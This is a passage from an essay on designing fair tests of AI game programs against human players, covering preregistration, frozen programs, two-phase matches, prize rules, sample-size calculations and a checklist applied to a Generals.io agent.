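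Other people can hold the tester to a plan only if they know when it was written. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends submitting the plan to a time-stamped public repository before collecting any data, and explaining every departure from it in the final report. A company that wants to keep its plan private for a while can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any later change to the file produces a different code, so once the company releases the plan, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Few testers take such steps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes a field for preregistration. A grant applicant on the funding website Manifund reports that this field was empty for all 635 benchmarks examined.

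Next the developers freeze the program and deposit a copy, or its hash, with an arbiter. They should experiment with prompts and settings before this point; the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats such experiments as part of designing the test. The frozen package has to include the opening book, search settings, thinking time and hardware, because changing any of them changes the opponent. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed papers on chess-playing language models and found five that estimated a rating. No two used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games, and papers often left out the opponents' settings and the hardware.

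Some programs learn between sessions, as Libratus did overnight. Their developers can freeze the learning procedure and its computing budget instead of the strategy. The claim then covers the program including what it learns during the match, and the human players should know that its strategy can change between sessions.

Both sides should get the same kind of access to their opponent, and game records are the easiest kind to equalise. The developers may study the players' past games before the freeze. Afterwards, the tester has the frozen program play a few hundred games against neutral opponents and gives the records to the human side, as Kasparov asked IBM to do on a smaller scale. A playable copy would give the human side much more information, and the machine side has no equivalent. But if the public will eventually be able to use the program, future opponents will have this access,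 and a test without it would miss weaknesses they could find.

The plan then sets the hours of practice, the tools and the pay. People should be able to use computers to prepare, since strong players do. Paying an hourly rate for practice and a bonus for each win avoids rewarding people for giving up early, which was a problem with METR's bonuses.

The number of games also has to be fixed in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant makes a false positive more likely. If access makes no difference, a tester who checks after each fifth of the games and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Requiring significance at the 1% level at each of the five checks keeps that chance below 5%.

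### Two phases and a prize

In the first phase, the players have practised with the rules, interface and time limit against other opponents, but have never seen the program play. Each plays only a few games, because someone who plays fifty is prepared for the program by the end. The organisers keep the games private until the phase is over.

The human side then gets its access, and the players should be able to pool what they learn, as the professionals who faced Libratus did, and to bring in coaches and programmers. In the second phase, the same people play the same frozen program under the same conditions.

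A few professionals may still miss a weakness that somebody else would find, so the organisers should also open the program to the public and offer a prize for repeatable wins. A program that wins 99% of its games has an 87% chance of losing at least one of 200, so a prize for a single win would mostly reward luck. The prize could instead require at least eight wins out of ten, which an entrant who wins 20% of games would achieve less than once in 10,000 tries. Anyone who manages it should explain the method and then play a second series, because with thousands of entrants someone could still succeed by luck.

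Afterwards the organisers publish the game records, the program's logs, any departures from the plan and the results of every player, including those who dropped out. Deep Blue's logs aroused suspicion largely because nobody had decided in advance who would see them and when.

*STREAM* is the most detailed standard for this kind of publication. It sets a minimum and a full-credit level for each criterion. A report gets full credit for describing the test conditions of its human baseline only if it covers the time allowed, the tools, the motivation and the time people actually spent on a typical question. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* was written for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, where there is no opponent to study, and its checklist has no separate item for how much the participants had practised.

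Standards for medical trials of AI cover changes to the algorithm. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), CONSORT-AI calls for researchers to report the algorithm's version and how they handled updates, and SPIRIT-AI requires them to plan for updates before the trial. A tester who follows both kinds of standard would still have to add opponent access and the two-phase results.

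### The same test for exams

An exam has no opponent, so the protocol requires unpublished questions instead of access to the opponent. Examiners write new questions, publish a hash of the exam paper, give the paper to both sides at the same time and release it afterwards. They set the same time limit, permitted tools and number of submissions for both sides. They should also record the computing power the system uses, because a time limit doesn't restrict it.

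*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gives a reason to require new questions. On tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the AI scored lower on the 2024 tasks than on the 2022 tasks, and lower still on the 2025 tasks, while the average contestant's score barely changed. Older tasks are more likely to be in a model's training data, so contamination would produce this pattern, although the newer tasks may also have suited the AI less. The AI and the contestants worked under substantially different conditions, so the study presents the human scores only as context.

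Testing in two phases can still be useful. People take one paper before practising the format and another after working through sample papers, and the system's developers get the same samples between its two attempts. Chollet did not expect practice to raise people's scores on ARC, but said this would need testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a program is expected to win 55% of its games against strong players who have never seen it, and its developers want to know whether 40 hours of access would cut that to 45%. The program would go from slight favourite to slight underdog. For win rates p₁ and p₂ in the two phases, the number of games needed in each is approximately

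n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here n = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 = 388, so the test needs roughly 390 games in each phase. Detecting a larger fall takes far fewer games.

| Program's win rate before access | After access | Games needed in each phase |
|---|---|---|
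| 90% | 50% | About 17 |
| 75% | 50% | About 55 |
| 55% | 45% | About 390 |
| 55% | 50% | About 1,560 |

The formula is rough for small numbers, and an exact test would need a few more than 17 games in the first case. Even so, a short match would reveal the kind of weakness that matters most, one that turns a near-certain loss into an even game.

Suppose the test produces these results:

| | Program's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
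|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 215 of 390 | 55% | 50% to 60% |
| After access | 176 of 390 | 45% | 40% to 50% |
| Fall | | 10 points | 3 to 17 points |

The report should give all three lines, because the total of 391 wins in 780 games describes neither phase. If the program had won 207 games in the second phase, the fall would have been 2 points, with an interval from −5 to 9. The developers could then say that access probably lowered the program's win rate by no more than 9 points, but not that it made no difference.

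These intervals treat the games as independent, but results from the same player tend to be correlated. Suppose ten professionals play 39 games each in a phase, and the results of any two games by the same player have a correlation of 0.02. By the formula that Parshakov used for rounds of Counter-Strike, the 390 games carry as much information as about 220 independent ones. If 39 players play ten games each, the equivalent is about 330. Using the same people in both phases helps, because a player's general strength then affects both scores equally, but players will still differ in how much they learn.

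The two phases also don't show why the program's win rate fell. The players may have benefited from studying the program, or just from 40 more hours of play. To separate the two, the tester could give a second group 40 hours of practice against a different program and compare the changes in the two groups, which takes about four times as many games in total. A tester who only wants to know whether the claim still holds after players prepare can skip this step, since the program has to cope with better players regardless of how they improved.

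### Objections

Such a test is expensive. At ten minutes each, 780 games take 130 hours, which would cost about $15,500 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts. Forty hours of practice for each of 39 players would add about $186,000. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test people and AI working together, and they discuss the same objection to studies with human participants. They suggest sharing platforms and recruitment, and using real participants mainly for systems close to deployment, after cheaper tests. In a game, the cheaper test would be to play the program against a trained exploiter like the ones that beat KataGo. A loss would disprove a claim of robustness without a year of work by professionals. It might still be worth finding out whether people can use the exploiter's method.

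A company that doesn't want to release a valuable model can let people play against it through a server without seeing its code. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) notes that the creator of the poker program Slumbot has offered this kind of access since 2021. The company can limit the number of games and log them to discourage copying. If some details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM* recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. A company that refuses all access can still publish its first-phase score, as long as it claims no more than that.

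Top professionals have too little time to spend months looking for bugs, but other people can find weaknesses for them to use. An amateur beat AWAKE with the trick that Akutsu later used, and a program found the weakness that Pelrine exploited in KataGo. Organisers can therefore pay programmers and strong amateurs to search, and ask the champions only to learn the results and play.

A more serious objection is that someone who has studied a program for months is not a typical user. Most users will never look for a system's weaknesses, so the first-phase score is the better guide for them. The second-phase score matters when someone gains from beating the system, and one person's discovery can spread quickly, as the attack on KataGo did. Which score matters more depends on who will face the system, so the tester should publish both.

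### A short form for published claims

Few published claims come from a test like this, but a reader can ask the same questions of any claim. Here are those questions applied to the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues, which has better evidence than most.

| Question | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|
| Who were the human opponents? | Everyone on the public ladder, including its two top-rated players |
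| Did the program stay the same? | Yes, one version throughout |
| What could the opponents study? | Recordings of all its games, but no private copy |
| What did the machine side learn from people? | Nothing during training, which used only self-play |
| Were the conditions normal for people? | Yes, at the game's usual speed |
| Was the number of games fixed? | A two-month window, but 15 later games against the top two players also count |
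| Are there separate results before and after study? | No |
| Did anyone pay people to look for weaknesses? | No |
| Can others check the result? | Yes, the recordings and training code are public |

The claim has therefore not been tested against an organised search. Some of the supporting figures also depend on choices that a plan would have settled. Straka and colleagues recalculated the ladder's ratings with six settings, and the chance that some other player was at least as strong as the agent ranged from 0.3% to 25%. The 15 late games hardly affect the 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, but eight of them count towards the 32–18 record against shimatetsu. If the agent won six of those eight, its record at the end of the window was 26–16, and the p-value rises from 0.032 to about 0.08.

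Because the recordings are public, anyone could fill in part of the missing row by splitting the 256 games against Mithraaaa into an earlier and a later half and comparing the agent's win rates. With 128 games in each half, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 15 percentage points.
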